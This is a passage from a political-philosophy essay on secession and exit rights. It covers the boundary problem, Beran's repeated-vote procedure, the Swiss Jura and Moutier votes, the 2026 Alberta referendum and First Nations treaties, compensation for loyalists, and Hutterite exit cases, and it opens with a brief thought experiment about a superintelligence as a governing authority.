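None of these writers discusses AI, so applying their arguments to a superintelligence is an inference. But voluntary outside help counts towards capacity in the Baarle case, and a superintelligence might supply teaching and medical care to a single household as easily as to a city. A parent could then secede without neglecting her child, and nobody would have to give up health care to leave. Angell and Huseby had to use an educated, childless adult as their example, but with enough help almost anyone with land could pass the capacity test.

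The remainder condition would also exclude far fewer people. A superintelligence that didn't need taxes or workers could lose most of its subjects and still protect the rest. It might also manage a territory with many gaps, which Wellman thought no state could do. And if an authority's claim to land depends on needing that land to do its work, as Wellman holds, a superintelligence would have a very weak claim to any one person's plot of land.

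All this assumes that the superintelligence chose to help. Angell and Huseby count only help that others give willingly, and they leave open whether anyone has a duty to give it. An American blockade of Amazonia would be wrong because it would stop willing sellers from supplying Amazonia. If a superintelligence were the only possible supplier, it could keep a household from qualifying by refusing to supply it, without interfering with any willing seller. To prevent that, the household would need a right to assistance as well as a right to be left alone, which is more than Angell and Huseby defend.

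Some kinds of help would also undo part of the exit. A leaver could take lessons and medicine from the superintelligence and remain outside its jurisdiction, just as residents of an independent Baarle enclave could use a Dutch school. But the two hermits on the stream need someone to make a final decision about the water. If the superintelligence made and enforced that decision, they would be back under its authority whenever they disagreed.

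## How a group vote on leaving counts those who disagree

A hermit who secedes alone outvotes nobody, but almost any larger group that votes on leaving will include people who disagree with the result. The number of people outvoted depends on the boundaries of the voting area. Many overlapping territories could pass Wellman's capacity test, and votes held in them would often produce different results.

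### Deciding who votes

A democratic vote gives each member of a group an equal say. If people dispute who belongs to the group, they could vote on that too, but someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings raised it against self-determination in 1956. Letting the people decide sounded reasonable, he wrote, but was ridiculous "because the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

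Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, uses Catalonia to show how the choice of voting area can decide the result. Suppose 51% of Catalans want independence, while 90% of all Spaniards, Catalans included, oppose it. Catalonia leaves if only Catalans vote and stays if all Spaniards do. Participants count equally in either vote, so we can't use equality to choose between the two.

Daniel Philpott, who derives secession from individual autonomy, would let only Catalans vote on independence. He argues that nobody's autonomy includes a power to restrict someone else's. Luque replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that Catalans and other Spaniards are separate groups. A woman in Barcelona who opposes independence could use Philpott's argument against the rest of Catalonia. David Copp would give the right to territorial societies whose members find their friends, spouses and colleagues among one another.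 Luque finds this too vague, since it could describe anything from a neighbourhood to the whole of Spain, depending on how broadly it is read.

Another answer is to give a vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects. But a secession affects the people left behind, the neighbouring states and their trading partners, so the electorate keeps growing. Buchanan made this objection to Copp. He thought Copp's appeal to equal respect required a worldwide referendum on borders, which few regions would win.

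Governments mostly hold these votes within boundaries that already exist. Only Albertans voted on Alberta's future in October 2026, because the province already had a border and a list of electors. This is convenient, and it stops separatists from drawing a boundary that suits them. But the Canadian Parliament drew Alberta's borders in 1905 for reasons that had nothing to do with who should leave Canada together.

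### Beran's repeated votes

Harry Beran, who holds that only a person's own consent can make her a member of a state, thought repeated majority votes could correct a badly chosen voting area. He illustrated the procedure with an imaginary state called Wysteria in *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), in a passage quoted in Graíño Ferrer and Kühn's *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*. The separatists choose where to hold the vote, say in North Wysteria. If a majority there wants to leave, any area within North Wysteria may then vote on whether to secede from it, and may stay with the rest of Wysteria if it prefers.

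In a 1998 essay, Beran added that the votes could continue until they reached a single community, meaning one not made up of smaller communities. If a smaller community and the larger one around it disagree about a border, the smaller one always gets its way.

The procedure removes much of the problem Jennings raised. Separatists can still choose the first area, but they gain little by including districts that don't want to join them, because those districts can vote themselves out again.

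Beran didn't think every such vote had to succeed. He would permit a secession only if it was "morally and practically possible", and in 1984 he listed six conditions that might justify refusing one:

1. The group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state.
2. It will not let its own sub-groups secede, although they could.
3. It wants to exploit or oppress a sub-group that can't secede, for instance because its members live scattered.
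4. Its land is not on the state's border, so its departure would create an enclave.
5. Its land is culturally, economically or militarily essential to the existing state.
6. Its land holds a disproportionately large share of the state's economic resources.

The condition about size resembles Wellman's capacity test, but it only restricts groups that want a state of their own. A hamlet on the new border that wants to remain in Wysteria doesn't need a government, so its size shouldn't matter. The condition about sub-groups requires separatists to offer others the exit they demand for themselves. Beran later became more relaxed about enclaves, accepting in the 1998 essay that some states might contain independent microstates or pockets of another country's land.

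Graíño Ferrer and Kühn object that Beran derives the right to secede from the individual but lets only a group use it. Somebody must still decide, before the last vote, where the smallest community ends. A mayor might see a village as one community, while the people living on opposite banks of its river see two. Beran's procedure doesn't remove this boundary problem, but it makes it much smaller, since a mistake about a village affects fewer people than a mistake about a province.

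Graíño Ferrer and Kühn also use the procedure to test whether separatists mean what they say about consent. Opponents of Catalan independence invented a region called Tabarnia, which covers Barcelona, Tarragona and the coast around them, and demanded its right to leave Catalonia and stay in Spain. Catalan separatists grant the historic valley of Aran a right to decide. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn argue that anyone who relies on free association must grant Tabarnia the same right, even though it has no history, so a separatist who refuses is relying on a claim about nations instead.

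Stephen Harper, later Canada's prime minister, proposed something similar for Quebec in a bill in the 1990s. It would have added a second question to any referendum on independence, asking voters whether their own community should separate from Quebec and remain in Canada if Quebec left. The bill did not become law.

### Counting the people a vote overrides

Suppose that four districts, each with 250 voters, hold a referendum on leaving a state.

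| District | For leaving | Against leaving | Result if it votes separately | Voters overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 50 | Leaves | 50 |
| East | 160 | 90 | Leaves | 90 |
| South | 150 | 100 | Leaves | 100 |
| West | 60 | 190 | Stays | 60 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | | 300 |

If the districts count their votes together, they all leave by 570 to 430, and the vote overrides 430 people. If each district decides for itself, North, East and South leave and West stays, which overrides 300 people. The improvement of 130 comes entirely from West, where the 190 people who voted to stay now get what they wanted and the 60 who voted to leave don't.

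Splitting an area under simple majority rule never increases the number of people overridden. Take two districts. In one, *a* people vote to leave and *b* to stay; in the other, *c* vote to leave and *d* to stay. A majority vote overrides whichever side is smaller, so a joint vote overrides min(*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*) people and separate votes override min(*a*, *b*) + min(*c*, *d*). The claim is that

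min(*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*) ≥ min(*a*, *b*) + min(*c*, *d*).

The smaller of *a* and *b* can't exceed *a*, and the smaller of *c* and *d* can't exceed *c*, so the right-hand side is at most *a* + *c*. It is likewise at most *b* + *d*, so it can't exceed the smaller of those two sums, which is the left-hand side. The same argument applies to every further split.

Splitting a vote reduces the number of people outvoted only when it separates areas whose majorities disagree. Separating North from East helps nobody, since most people in both districts want to leave.

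The number of people overridden reaches zero only when every unit is unanimous. A street might be unanimous, and a unit of one person always is. Beran claimed that repeated majority votes maximise the number of people who live in a political association they and their partners want. By this count, reaching that maximum requires letting each voter decide separately, unless neighbours already agree. Beran's procedure stops at the community, so it still overrides people who disagree with the rest of their village. If only consent can make those people members of a state, a vote by their neighbours is a poor substitute for it.

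### What the count leaves out

The example assumes that each voter cares only about which state her own district ends up in. Most people also care which other districts leave. Suppose that 40 of South's 150 votes for leaving came from people who work in West's harbour and want independence only if West becomes independent too. Once West has decided to stay, those 40 switch sides and South votes 140 to 110 to stay. South's decision might then change some votes in East.

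With preferences like these, there may be no stable result. For example, North, East and South might all dislike being alone, and dislike a union of all three even more. North would most like to share a state with East, East with South, and South with North. If North and East formed a state, East would leave to join South. South would then leave East for North, and North would leave South for East, which brings back the first pair. Each time, the district left out would agree to the new union because it dislikes being alone.

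The count also leaves out geography. If West lies between North and the other districts, its 190 loyal voters can stay in the old state only by cutting the new one in two. Voting by district helps even less if opponents are evenly mixed. If every district had divided in the same proportions as the whole area, 430 people would have lost whether the districts voted together or separately. Beran and Philpott both require a seceding group to be territorially concentrated, so a minority spread across every street has no place where it can outvote its neighbours.

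Graíño Ferrer and Kühn point out that people seldom settle somewhere because they want to share a government with the neighbours. They move for work or a house they can afford, so whether an opponent of secession can escape it often depends on chance. Letting local majorities decide borders would also give people a new reason to change who lives where before the vote. Beran thought his procedure would have redrawn some borders in the former Yugoslavia, and that Serbian communities in Croatia and Bosnia would have joined Serbia. In a war like the one that followed Yugoslavia's collapse, armies could produce the required majority by driving people out. A fair version of the procedure would have to count the people who had fled.

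Shared services are a separate problem. The four districts may depend on one hospital in North and one reservoir in West. They can still share these across a new border, but they will need agreements to run what a single council ran before. Smaller units need more of these agreements, and the number of voters overridden doesn't reflect the work they require.

The count of people overridden by a secession vote leaves out everyone outside the voting area. Luque imagines the richest neighbourhood of Barcelona deciding to leave the city. If its residents voted unanimously, the count would be zero, even though the rest of Barcelona might lose a large part of the city's revenue. Beran would leave such matters to negotiations between the two governments. Luque thinks equal respect gives the other residents a say in the secession itself, and sees no obvious reason why free association should take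 priority. But if the other residents had a full vote, the richest neighbourhood could never leave, and neither could a poor one that the city depended on for land or water. Negotiation seems the better way to protect the other residents, as long as the leavers can't abandon it and secede anyway.

### Four rounds of voting in the Jura

Switzerland has used repeated votes to divide a canton. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna gave most of the Jura, a mainly French-speaking region, to the largely German-speaking canton of Bern. The northern Jura was mostly Catholic, while the south was mostly Protestant, like Bern. In 1970 Bern amended its constitution to let the region vote on forming its own canton. The amendment also let dissenting districts, and then communes, vote afterwards.

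All seven districts of the Jura voted on 23 June 1974. The new canton won by 36,802 votes to 34,057.

| District | For a new canton | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delémont | 11,070 | 2,948 |
| Porrentruy | 9,603 | 4,566 |
| Franches-Montagnes | 3,573 | 1,058 |
| Moutier | 7,069 | 9,330 |
| Courtelary | 3,123 | 10,260 |
| La Neuveville | 931 | 1,776 |
| Laufen | 1,433 | 4,119 |

If this vote had been final, it would have taken 34,057 people out of Bern against their wishes. The three northern districts wanted a new canton and the other four didn't, so letting each district follow its own majority would have reduced the number of people overridden to 21,128.

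In the second round, on 16 March 1975, the districts of Moutier, Courtelary and La Neuveville all voted to stay in Bern. The vote was closest in Moutier, where about 9,900 people voted to stay and 7,700 to leave. German-speaking Laufen also stayed that September, but moved to the canton of Basel-Landschaft in 1994.

In the third round, communes along the new border could switch sides. Eight communes in the Moutier district joined the Jura, while German-speaking Roggenburg chose Bern. The town of Moutier voted by 2,540 to 2,151 to remain Bernese. Once these local votes had settled the border, voters across Switzerland approved the new canton by a large majority in 1978, and it came into being on 1 January 1979.

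Many separatists hated the result. They had campaigned for one canton covering the whole French-speaking Jura, and the later votes had cut it in half. The 24,246 people in the northern districts who voted for a new canton got a smaller one than the June 1974 ballot had proposed, so counting them all as satisfied overstates what the later votes achieved.

The rules about connected land also excluded some people with a clear preference. Vellerat, a village of about 70 inhabitants, favoured the Jura but could not vote on joining it in 1975 because it did not touch the new canton's border. It declared itself a "free commune" in 1982 and joined the Jura in 1996.

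The fourth round took place in the town of Moutier, where the dispute had continued. A consultative vote in 1998 went in Bern's favour by 41 votes. In 2017 the town chose the Jura by 137 votes, but the authorities in Bern annulled the result because of irregularities. The town voted again on 28 March 2021 and chose the Jura by 2,114 votes to 1,740. The neighbouring village of Belprahon, which held its own vote after Moutier's in 2017, narrowly chose to stay in Bern. Voters in both cantons approved the terms of the transfer in 2024, and Moutier became part of the Jura on 1 January 2026.

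All this happened within one federation. A Moutier resident on the losing side of the 2021 vote got a different canton's taxes and schools but kept her Swiss citizenship, currency and federal courts, and could return to the canton of Bern by moving a few kilometres. The procedure might not have worked so peacefully if the border had been international.

### How large a majority should be

Moutier changed canton with about 55% of the vote. Those who lost the 1975 vote could try again in later decades, but a successful secession from a state is much harder to undo. A region that votes to stay can usually vote again, but if it leaves by a handful of votes and regrets it a year later, the old state need not take it back. This is the best reason to require more than a simple majority, since a brief shift in opinion should not decide something that lasts for generations.

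In a referendum on 30 October 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 2,362,648 votes to 2,308,360. The margin of about 54,000 votes was smaller than the number of ballots election officials rejected as spoiled, roughly 86,000. Three years later, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate secession only if a clear majority voted for it on a clear question. The court also said that democracy means more than simple majority rule, and noted that constitutions often require wider support for fundamental changes.

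The court gave no percentage and left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority, so each side supplied its own answer. The federal Clarity Act of 2000 lets the House of Commons judge a result after the vote, taking into account the size of the majority and the turnout. Quebec passed a law the same year under which 50% of the valid votes plus one is enough. Whatever the right number is, a threshold that one side can set after seeing the result is hard to defend, because voters should know beforehand what their vote would do.

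Requiring a supermajority may also discourage threats to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposes putting a right to secede in a constitution because a region could threaten to leave whenever it lost an argument, and so gain a veto over the majority. Buchanan replies that supermajorities, waiting periods and similar requirements would make the threat less useful without abolishing the right. Ethiopia's constitution includes a right of this kind, which requires a two-thirds vote in the legislature of the nation that wants to leave and gives the federal government three years to organise a referendum.

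But a supermajority rule protects people who want to stay by overriding more of those who want to leave. In the four-district example, 57% voted to leave in the joint vote. Under a two-thirds rule, all four districts would stay, and 430 people would get their way over 570. This happened on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1998, when about 62% voted to leave the federation with Saint Kitts but the constitution required two-thirds. Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006 with 55.5%, just above the 55% threshold the European Union had insisted on. Wellman, whom Luque quotes, defends majority rule by pointing out that if a region can't leave unilaterally, 1% of its people could force the other 99% to remain.

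The case for a supermajority depends on showing that it is worse to take someone out of her state against her will than to keep her in it. This is often true, because a loyal citizen may lose her citizenship, her currency and the courts she relied on, while a disappointed separatist keeps what she had and can campaign again. But if the state persecutes the region, staying is the greater harm, and it would be perverse to require a two-thirds majority from the victims.

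Beran's procedure also works badly with supermajorities. The inequality above holds for simple majorities but can fail under a higher threshold. Together, North and East vote 360 to 140 to leave, which is 72%. Under a two-thirds rule both leave, and the vote overrides 140 people. If they vote separately, North leaves with 80%, but East has only 64% and must stay. That overrides 50 people in North and 160 in East, a total of 210, so splitting the area overrides 70 more people.

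One could avoid this by requiring a two-thirds vote to leave, then letting any district stay behind by a simple majority. North and East would pass the first vote together, and neither would choose to stay. If West had been part of the same area, it could have stayed in the old state by a simple majority. But separatists would have more to gain from choosing the area for the first vote carefully, since strong support in North could carry East past a threshold it couldn't reach alone.

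### Alberta and the First Nations

*Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) lists 1,556,316 votes (74.9%) for remaining in Canada and 520,233 (25.1%) for starting the separation process in the vote of 19 October 2026. These official figures differ slightly from the early ones. Turnout was 70.4%. The vote was not binding, and Premier Danielle Smith promised not to call another on separation while in office, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026).

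Support for separation was much higher in some places. In Drayton Valley–Devon, south-west of Edmonton, 11,603 people voted to pursue it and 14,085 to stay. Lac Ste. Anne–Parkland and West Yellowhead also had separatist minorities of at least 40%. Letting these three districts decide separately would not have satisfied any more voters, because all three voted to stay, as the province did. Smaller areas inside them may have voted to pursue separation. Under Beran's procedure, separatists could have asked for a vote in those areas, though any area they won would probably have been an enclave.

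First Nations argue that, whatever the vote count, a province can't take their treaty land out of Canada without them. Their treaties with the Crown cover almost all of Alberta. Before the referendum, separatists had collected almost 302,000 signatures, by their own count, on a petition for a vote on independence. Justice Shaina Leonard quashed the petition in May 2026. She found that it should not have been issued under provincial law and that the government had neglected its duty to consult First Nations (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta files appeal on court decision to throw out separatist referendum petition*). Smith called the ruling anti-democratic, and her government appealed. Five days after the referendum, she said the appeal would go ahead (Hunt, 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*).

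*Treaty Obligations and the Alberta Referendum Vote* (2026), from First Peoples Law, a law firm that works for First Nations, cites an article by its lawyer Bruce McIvor. He argues that Alberta's secession would need First Nations' consent, not just consultation, and that the province has no power to cancel the treaties.

First Nations have voted separately before. The James Bay Crees held their own referendum six days before Quebec's in 1995, and Parliament Audit's *When Quebec Tried to Leave Canada, the Crees Voted First* (2026) reports that 96.3% voted to stay in Canada. The Inuit of northern Quebec also voted to stay. Under Beran's rule that a smaller community prevails over the larger one around it, Quebec could not have taken either group out of Canada.

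That rule would help Alberta's First Nations less. It would let a reserve stay in Canada if its residents voted to, but the treaties also promised hunting and fishing rights over land far beyond the reserves. A reserve that stayed would be inside a foreign country, and its members would need that country's permission to hunt where their treaty now lets them. Redrawing the border around the reserves wouldn't preserve the agreement they want to protect, because it covers the whole territory.

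If McIvor is right that secession needs the consent of First Nations, a First Nation of a few hundred people could prevent a province of about five million from leaving. Wellman's remark about the 1% would apply directly to this case. The First Nations could answer that their claim comes from being parties to a treaty, not from being a minority that lost a vote. In ordinary law, one party's neighbours can't release the other party from its promises, however many of them vote for it.

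## What a departing group owes its dissenting members

When a province secedes by majority vote, the people who voted to stay lose their country without moving. If the vote fails, separatists remain in a state they don't want, but they can campaign again, so they usually lose less than loyalists do when a vote succeeds.

Most writers on secession ask little more of the new state than that it respect the rights of dissenting minorities. Every state already owes its minorities that, so this requirement gives nothing extra to people whom the secession has harmed.

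### Why people move after a secession

Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, argues that every theory of secession must assume some people will leave their homes. He uses "population transfer" to mean the move of a significant group whose members don't want to live in the state where the split has left them. Governments have often forced such moves, as Greece and Turkey did under their 1923 agreement to exchange populations.

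Philosophers tend to treat these episodes either as crimes that a just secession would avoid or as a matter for refugee theory. Lister thinks both responses overlook people who move by choice. Even if the new government treats everyone well, some loyalists will want to leave, and it would be unjust to stop them. They are not refugees, because nobody has persecuted them.

He then argues that a secession wrongs these loyalists in the same way that suppressing a secession wrongs separatists. He is mainly responding to Christopher Wellman, who holds that a state disrespects people individually when it stops them from forming a viable state of their own. The loyalists also belonged to a group that was able and willing to run a state, the whole country, until the secession broke it up against their will. Because of the boundary problem, the separatists can't simply claim that theirs was the right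 group.

If this is correct, the departing group owes the loyalists more than a vote and continued civil rights. The separatists had both in the old state, and Wellman doesn't think that settled their claim.

Wellman could reply that somebody has to lose, and that it is better to disappoint the smaller number. That may justify allowing the secession, but the losers may still have a claim afterwards. Lister accepts that a secession can be permissible if the new state compensates the losers. This resembles Nozick's view that a protection agency may restrain a lone householder if it compensates her.

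Lister's argument seems to apply to more people than he wants. A woman in Ontario who loved an undivided Canada would also lose it if Quebec left, but Lister says the new state arguably doesn't violate the rights of anyone in what remains of the old one. Unlike a loyalist in Quebec, she would still be a Canadian in Canada. This suggests that the main wrong to the loyalist is having a change of state imposed on her, and that losing her old political association matters less.

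Lister relies on this simpler idea when discussing secession by agreement. He imagines that Spain wants Florida back and that the rest of the United States, tired of paying for hurricane damage, votes to hand it over. Floridians who objected would have a complaint even if everybody else in both countries agreed. A majority may not replace a person's citizenship without her consent, and dissenters face the same treatment when two halves of a country agree to part.

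### Who pays for the move

Which state owes compensation depends on why the secession happened. In each case, the dissenter may stay in the new state with full rights or move to the old state, which must admit her.

| Situation | Who owes compensation, according to Lister | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A region leaves although it has suffered no injustice | The new state | It took dissenters out of the state they wanted |
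| A region leaves to escape serious injustice | The old state | Its injustice caused the split |
| The new state then mistreats the dissenters | Both states | The old state's injustice led to the split, and the new state had no right to persecute anyone |
| Both sides agree to separate | Both states | Neither may change a person's citizenship without her consent |

When a state splits by agreement, Lister would let every citizen keep either nationality, wherever she lives. If a state forbids its residents to hold both, people on the wrong side of the border are owed help with moving.

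The aim is to let dissenters live under their old state again without ruinous cost. The new state could, for example, act as buyer of last resort for their homes and businesses at the price before the split. If a house was worth $300,000 then and would fetch $240,000 now, its owner could sell it to the new state for $300,000 and leave. The new state doesn't have to make dissenters as happy as they were before. Lister thinks nobody is owed money just for losing a political argument, which is part of living in a democracy.

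A guaranteed house price would be awkward to administer. Prices might start falling during the campaign, so the parties would have to agree on an earlier valuation date. Because the ballot is secret, an owner who voted for independence could claim to be a dissenter once her house lost value. The state would probably have to make the offer to everyone who moved back to the old country, which a few people would exploit. Tenants would gain nothing from the guarantee and would need help with rent and moving costs instead.

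Lister points out that making separatists pay for each dissenter who leaves also gives them less reason to draw a boundary around a rich district that doesn't want to join them. But the same rule makes secession harder for poor regions than for rich ones. A poor region that had suffered no injustice would owe the full cost if it left a superintelligence's jurisdiction. The superintelligence could probably rehouse all the dissenters at little cost, but it would only have to readmit them.

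Separatists who live outside the new state get less. If Quebec left unilaterally, some French speakers elsewhere in Canada would want to move there, but Lister sees no reason for Canada to pay for their move, because Canada would not have changed anyone's citizenship. If a secession vote fails, the separatists have no new state to move to, though they keep the general right to emigrate.

### Keeping a nationality by moving

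Peace treaties have dealt with the loyalist's problem through a right of option, which lets a person in transferred territory choose which state's nationality to hold. After its defeat by Prussia and its German allies, France ceded Alsace and part of Lorraine to the new German Empire, without a plebiscite, in the Treaty of Frankfurt of 10 May 1871. Article 2 let people who came from the territory and lived there remain French if they declared their choice and moved their residence to France by 1 October 1872. They could keep their land and buildings in the ceded territory.

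About 160,000 residents, roughly a tenth of the population, declared for France, but only around 50,000 moved. Germany treated the rest as Germans. A shopkeeper in Strasbourg therefore had to give up her life there to keep her French nationality. The treaty protected her property and her right to leave, which was more than most conquered people had received, but it didn't require anyone to help her find a home or a living in France. She got the choice that Lister's standard requires, but not the compensation.

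The duty to move made the option much less valuable, although the winning state had a reason for it. It might not want many people in its new province to owe allegiance to the country that had lost it. That worry is understandable after a war but much weaker after a peaceful separation, when the loyalists would be in the same position as other foreign residents.

In 1999 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on what happens to people's nationality when territory changes hands. Under the articles, everyone who was a national of the old state has a right to the nationality of at least one of the states involved. People who live in the successor state's territory are presumed to acquire its nationality. The articles also provide that the change of sovereignty doesn't affect people's status as habitual residents, which seems to leave little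 room for a rule like Frankfurt's. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in 2000, but they are not a treaty.

The Commission's articles give the right of option to everyone in territory that one state transfers to another. When part of a state secedes, they give the right only to people who qualify for the nationality of both states. A loyalist who has always lived in the seceding region and has no other tie to the old state may not qualify. She won't be stateless, but she may get a nationality she voted against, which is the wrong Lister describes.

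### When the new state is illiberal

Some people come to disagree with their group only after it has left. A religious minority might secede to protect its way of life, and a woman who voted for independence might lose her faith ten years later.

In *Secession*, Allen Buchanan allowed that a group might in principle secede to preserve its culture, but only under strict conditions. For example, the culture had to be in real danger, with no milder way to protect it. The group also could not secede to found an illiberal state, one that fails to uphold basic civil and political rights and that people are not free to leave. As he words it, the condition seems to exclude only states with both faults, so a harsh religious state that let people leave might pass.

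Webb explains why a defender of secession might accept such a state. If groups have a right to govern themselves that doesn't derive from any other value, illiberal groups have it too. If the right rests on each person's autonomy and equality, hardly anyone could use it to leave a liberal state, because liberal states already protect both. A theory that required seceders to be liberal would therefore exclude many of the movements that want independence. Webb reports that Wellman, however, denies the right to groups that would create a less just or less democratic state.

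The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who would let people leave a state simply because they want to, relies most heavily on exit. He imagines a free society as an archipelago of communities, each with its own authority, in "a sea of mutual toleration". According to Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006), Kukathas regards the right to leave one's community as inalienable and as the individual's only fundamental right. A community may not hold a member who wants to leave, whatever her reason. But as long as she is free to leave, the state should not reform the community, even if its members live by rules that most liberals would find oppressive.

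The right of exit gives the lone dissenter a protection that no majority can vote away, but it leaves her with few others. Kukathas adds that communities may not treat members cruelly or degradingly, but Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Kukathas's argument. If exit is the only right a member needs, it is unclear why the state should also protect her from cruelty.

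### What can make the right to leave empty

Green also disputes Kukathas's claim that the freedom to leave is enough protection. He accepts that people can freely take on large risks, but liberals don't think a citizen's freedom to emigrate excuses her state from respecting her other rights. So Kukathas has to show that leaving a church or an ethnic community is less risky than leaving a country, by enough that members of these groups can do without other rights.

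Leaving a community that has seceded means leaving a country. Kukathas thinks a substantive freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to the person who goes. Someone who walks out of a strict religious community in Manitoba is still a Canadian and can use the same courts and hospitals as everybody else. If the community were independent, she would arrive at the border as a foreigner, and Canada would not have to let her in unless she was still its citizen. A group that secedes therefore makes exit harder for its members, which is a reason to demand more from it than from a community that stays.

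The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known objection to Kukathas in 2002, arguing that women often have the most reason to leave and the least ability to do so. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up expecting to obey. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) lists further barriers that feminist critics have identified: a woman who leaves may lose her property, custody of her children, and her family and friends.

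Okin observed that members who can credibly threaten to leave have more influence over the group. The people least able to leave therefore have the least chance of changing its rules.

Fagan thinks some obstacles to leaving are more fundamental than money or family pressure. He cites research by Sawitri Saharso on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law let them divorce, but some would have faced banishment from their community, and parents who took a daughter back risked disgrace. Being a wife was also so central to some of these women's sense of who they were that leaving would have meant becoming a different person.

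Kukathas responds to arguments from upbringing by saying that people are free if they may act on their preferences, wherever those preferences came from. This is partly reasonable, since everyone's values come partly from how they grew up. An outsider also can't easily tell a woman who is unable to imagine leaving from one who has thought about it and wants to stay. But his response doesn't address the situation of a woman who has already decided to leave and has no money, no job and no one to take her in. A state can help her without judging anyone's beliefs.

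Zucker recommends that kind of help. She would first remove discriminatory barriers to welfare and legal aid, so that a woman could leave a bad marriage and support her children. She also rejects the assumption that exit must be all or nothing. Someone might withdraw from one practice, such as arranged marriage, and otherwise remain part of her community. This is close to opting out of some of an authority's rules while remaining in its jurisdiction, and it may suit more people than leaving does. But partial exit requires an outside authority strong enough to protect people from retaliation, and a community that has seceded may have no authority above it.

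### Leaving a Hutterite colony with nothing

The Hutterites, a Christian group with many farming colonies in western Canada, hold all their property in common. Esau writes in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that someone who leaves a colony takes only her skills with her unless the colony gives her something. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether that was lawful.

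A Manitoba colony expelled several members who had converted to the Radio Church of God. The expelled members asked for a share of the assets they had helped build. The court upheld the expulsions and refused them any share. In its view, the property belonged to a religious community whose rules they had accepted, and under those rules people who left the faith got nothing. Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought freedom of religion must include the freedom to give up a religion, and that a church can't make rules that in effect deprive its members of that freedom.

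There are good reasons for the majority's view. Adults joined the colony knowing they would own nothing individually, and the others would find it hard to live communally if anyone could withdraw a share at will. The law is also fairly consistent. Under the Federal Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the government could tax Hutterites on the subsistence they received but not on an equal share of their colony's profits. If the profits weren't theirs for tax purposes, it is harder to say the colony took a member's share when he left.

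A Hutterite who works for the colony for thirty years earns no wages, so if he stops believing, he has to pretend to believe or start again in middle age without money. In *Should Liberal Democracy Respect Group Rights that Discriminate against Women and Apostates?*, Cohen-Almagor (2023) holds that Hutterite members lacked a reasonable right to exit and argues that people should be able to leave their community without penalty.

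A second case gave members better procedures but no money. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992) began with a quarrel over a hog feeder. Daniel Hofer Sr. said he had invented it, but another colony held a patent on a similar one, and he refused to stop making his. His colony told him that by rejecting its punishment he had expelled himself. The court held that a colony must tell a member when it is considering expelling him and let him answer before it decides. According to Esau, the colony then gave proper notice and expelled him and his supporters again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions and confirmed that the expelled members were owed nothing.

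Departing groups have done better than individuals. After a dispute over leadership split one branch of the Hutterites in the 1990s, two factions fought for control of several Manitoba colonies. Their leaders eventually agreed to divide the colonies' property in proportion to each faction's numbers. A faction could leave with its share, while a single convert left with nothing. One justification is that both factions still claimed to be true Hutterites, whereas the convert had changed his religion. But a large faction can also keep a colony in court for years, and this bargaining power is a poor reason to give it a better right to the property than an individual has.

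Older Canadian church law could favour a lone dissenter even more. If donors had given land for a particular denomination, a congregation that voted to join another could lose its building to members who stayed loyal. In an 1867 Ontario case, a judge suggested that one loyal member would be enough to keep the building. In such disputes the departing majority leaves the property behind, whereas a seceding province takes its territory with it.

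Angell and Huseby's limit on what secessionists may take suggests an equal share of the colony's assets for a Hutterite who leaves. In a colony with 80 members and $16 million in assets, that share is $200,000. If 20 members left in the same year, the colony would have to find $4 million and might need to sell land. Lister's approach seems to suit this case better. He asks what it would take to make leaving possible, which might be a year or two of rent and training. The colony could survive paying that, and a member who had lost his faith would not have to pretend to believe to avoid destitution.

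### Children who never chose the group

The Hutterites baptise only adults, so every full member has formally chosen to join. But a young person who refuses baptism faces much the same prospects as an adult who leaves. In the *Lakeside* case, three of the people the colony tried to remove were young men not yet baptised. The court treated them as residents whom the colony could expel only for breaking its rules. This protected their homes but gave them no vote. Baptised women have no vote either, because only baptised men vote at colony meetings.

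Schooling largely determines whether children can leave later. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14. Justice Douglas dissented in part because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish to become one. Cohen-Almagor would require an education that lets people join the wider society comfortably if they wish. Communities such as the Amish could object that this teaches children to leave. Any education good enough to make leaving possible will encourage it somewhat, but people without that education would find it hard to use their right to leave.

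A group can also wrong children by shutting them out. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and married a man from outside it. The Pueblo refused her children membership, although it accepted the children of men who had married outsiders. Her children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults, but they could not vote in tribal elections and had no right to remain after her death. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, out of respect for the Pueblo's self-government. Cohen-Almagor and the philosopher Will Kymlicka once argued that liberal states should stay out of indigenous affairs, but Cohen-Almagor now thinks the state should have protected Martinez and her children. The Pueblo had a serious counterargument, because the courts that would have reviewed its decisions belonged to the people who had conquered it.

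Nationality law has usually let parents decide for their children. Under the Treaty of Versailles (1919), a German living in territory that passed to Poland could choose to keep German nationality. A husband's choice covered his wife, and parents' choices covered children under 18. Somebody has to decide for a baby, but there is less reason to hold her to that decision at 18, when she may want the country her parents rejected.

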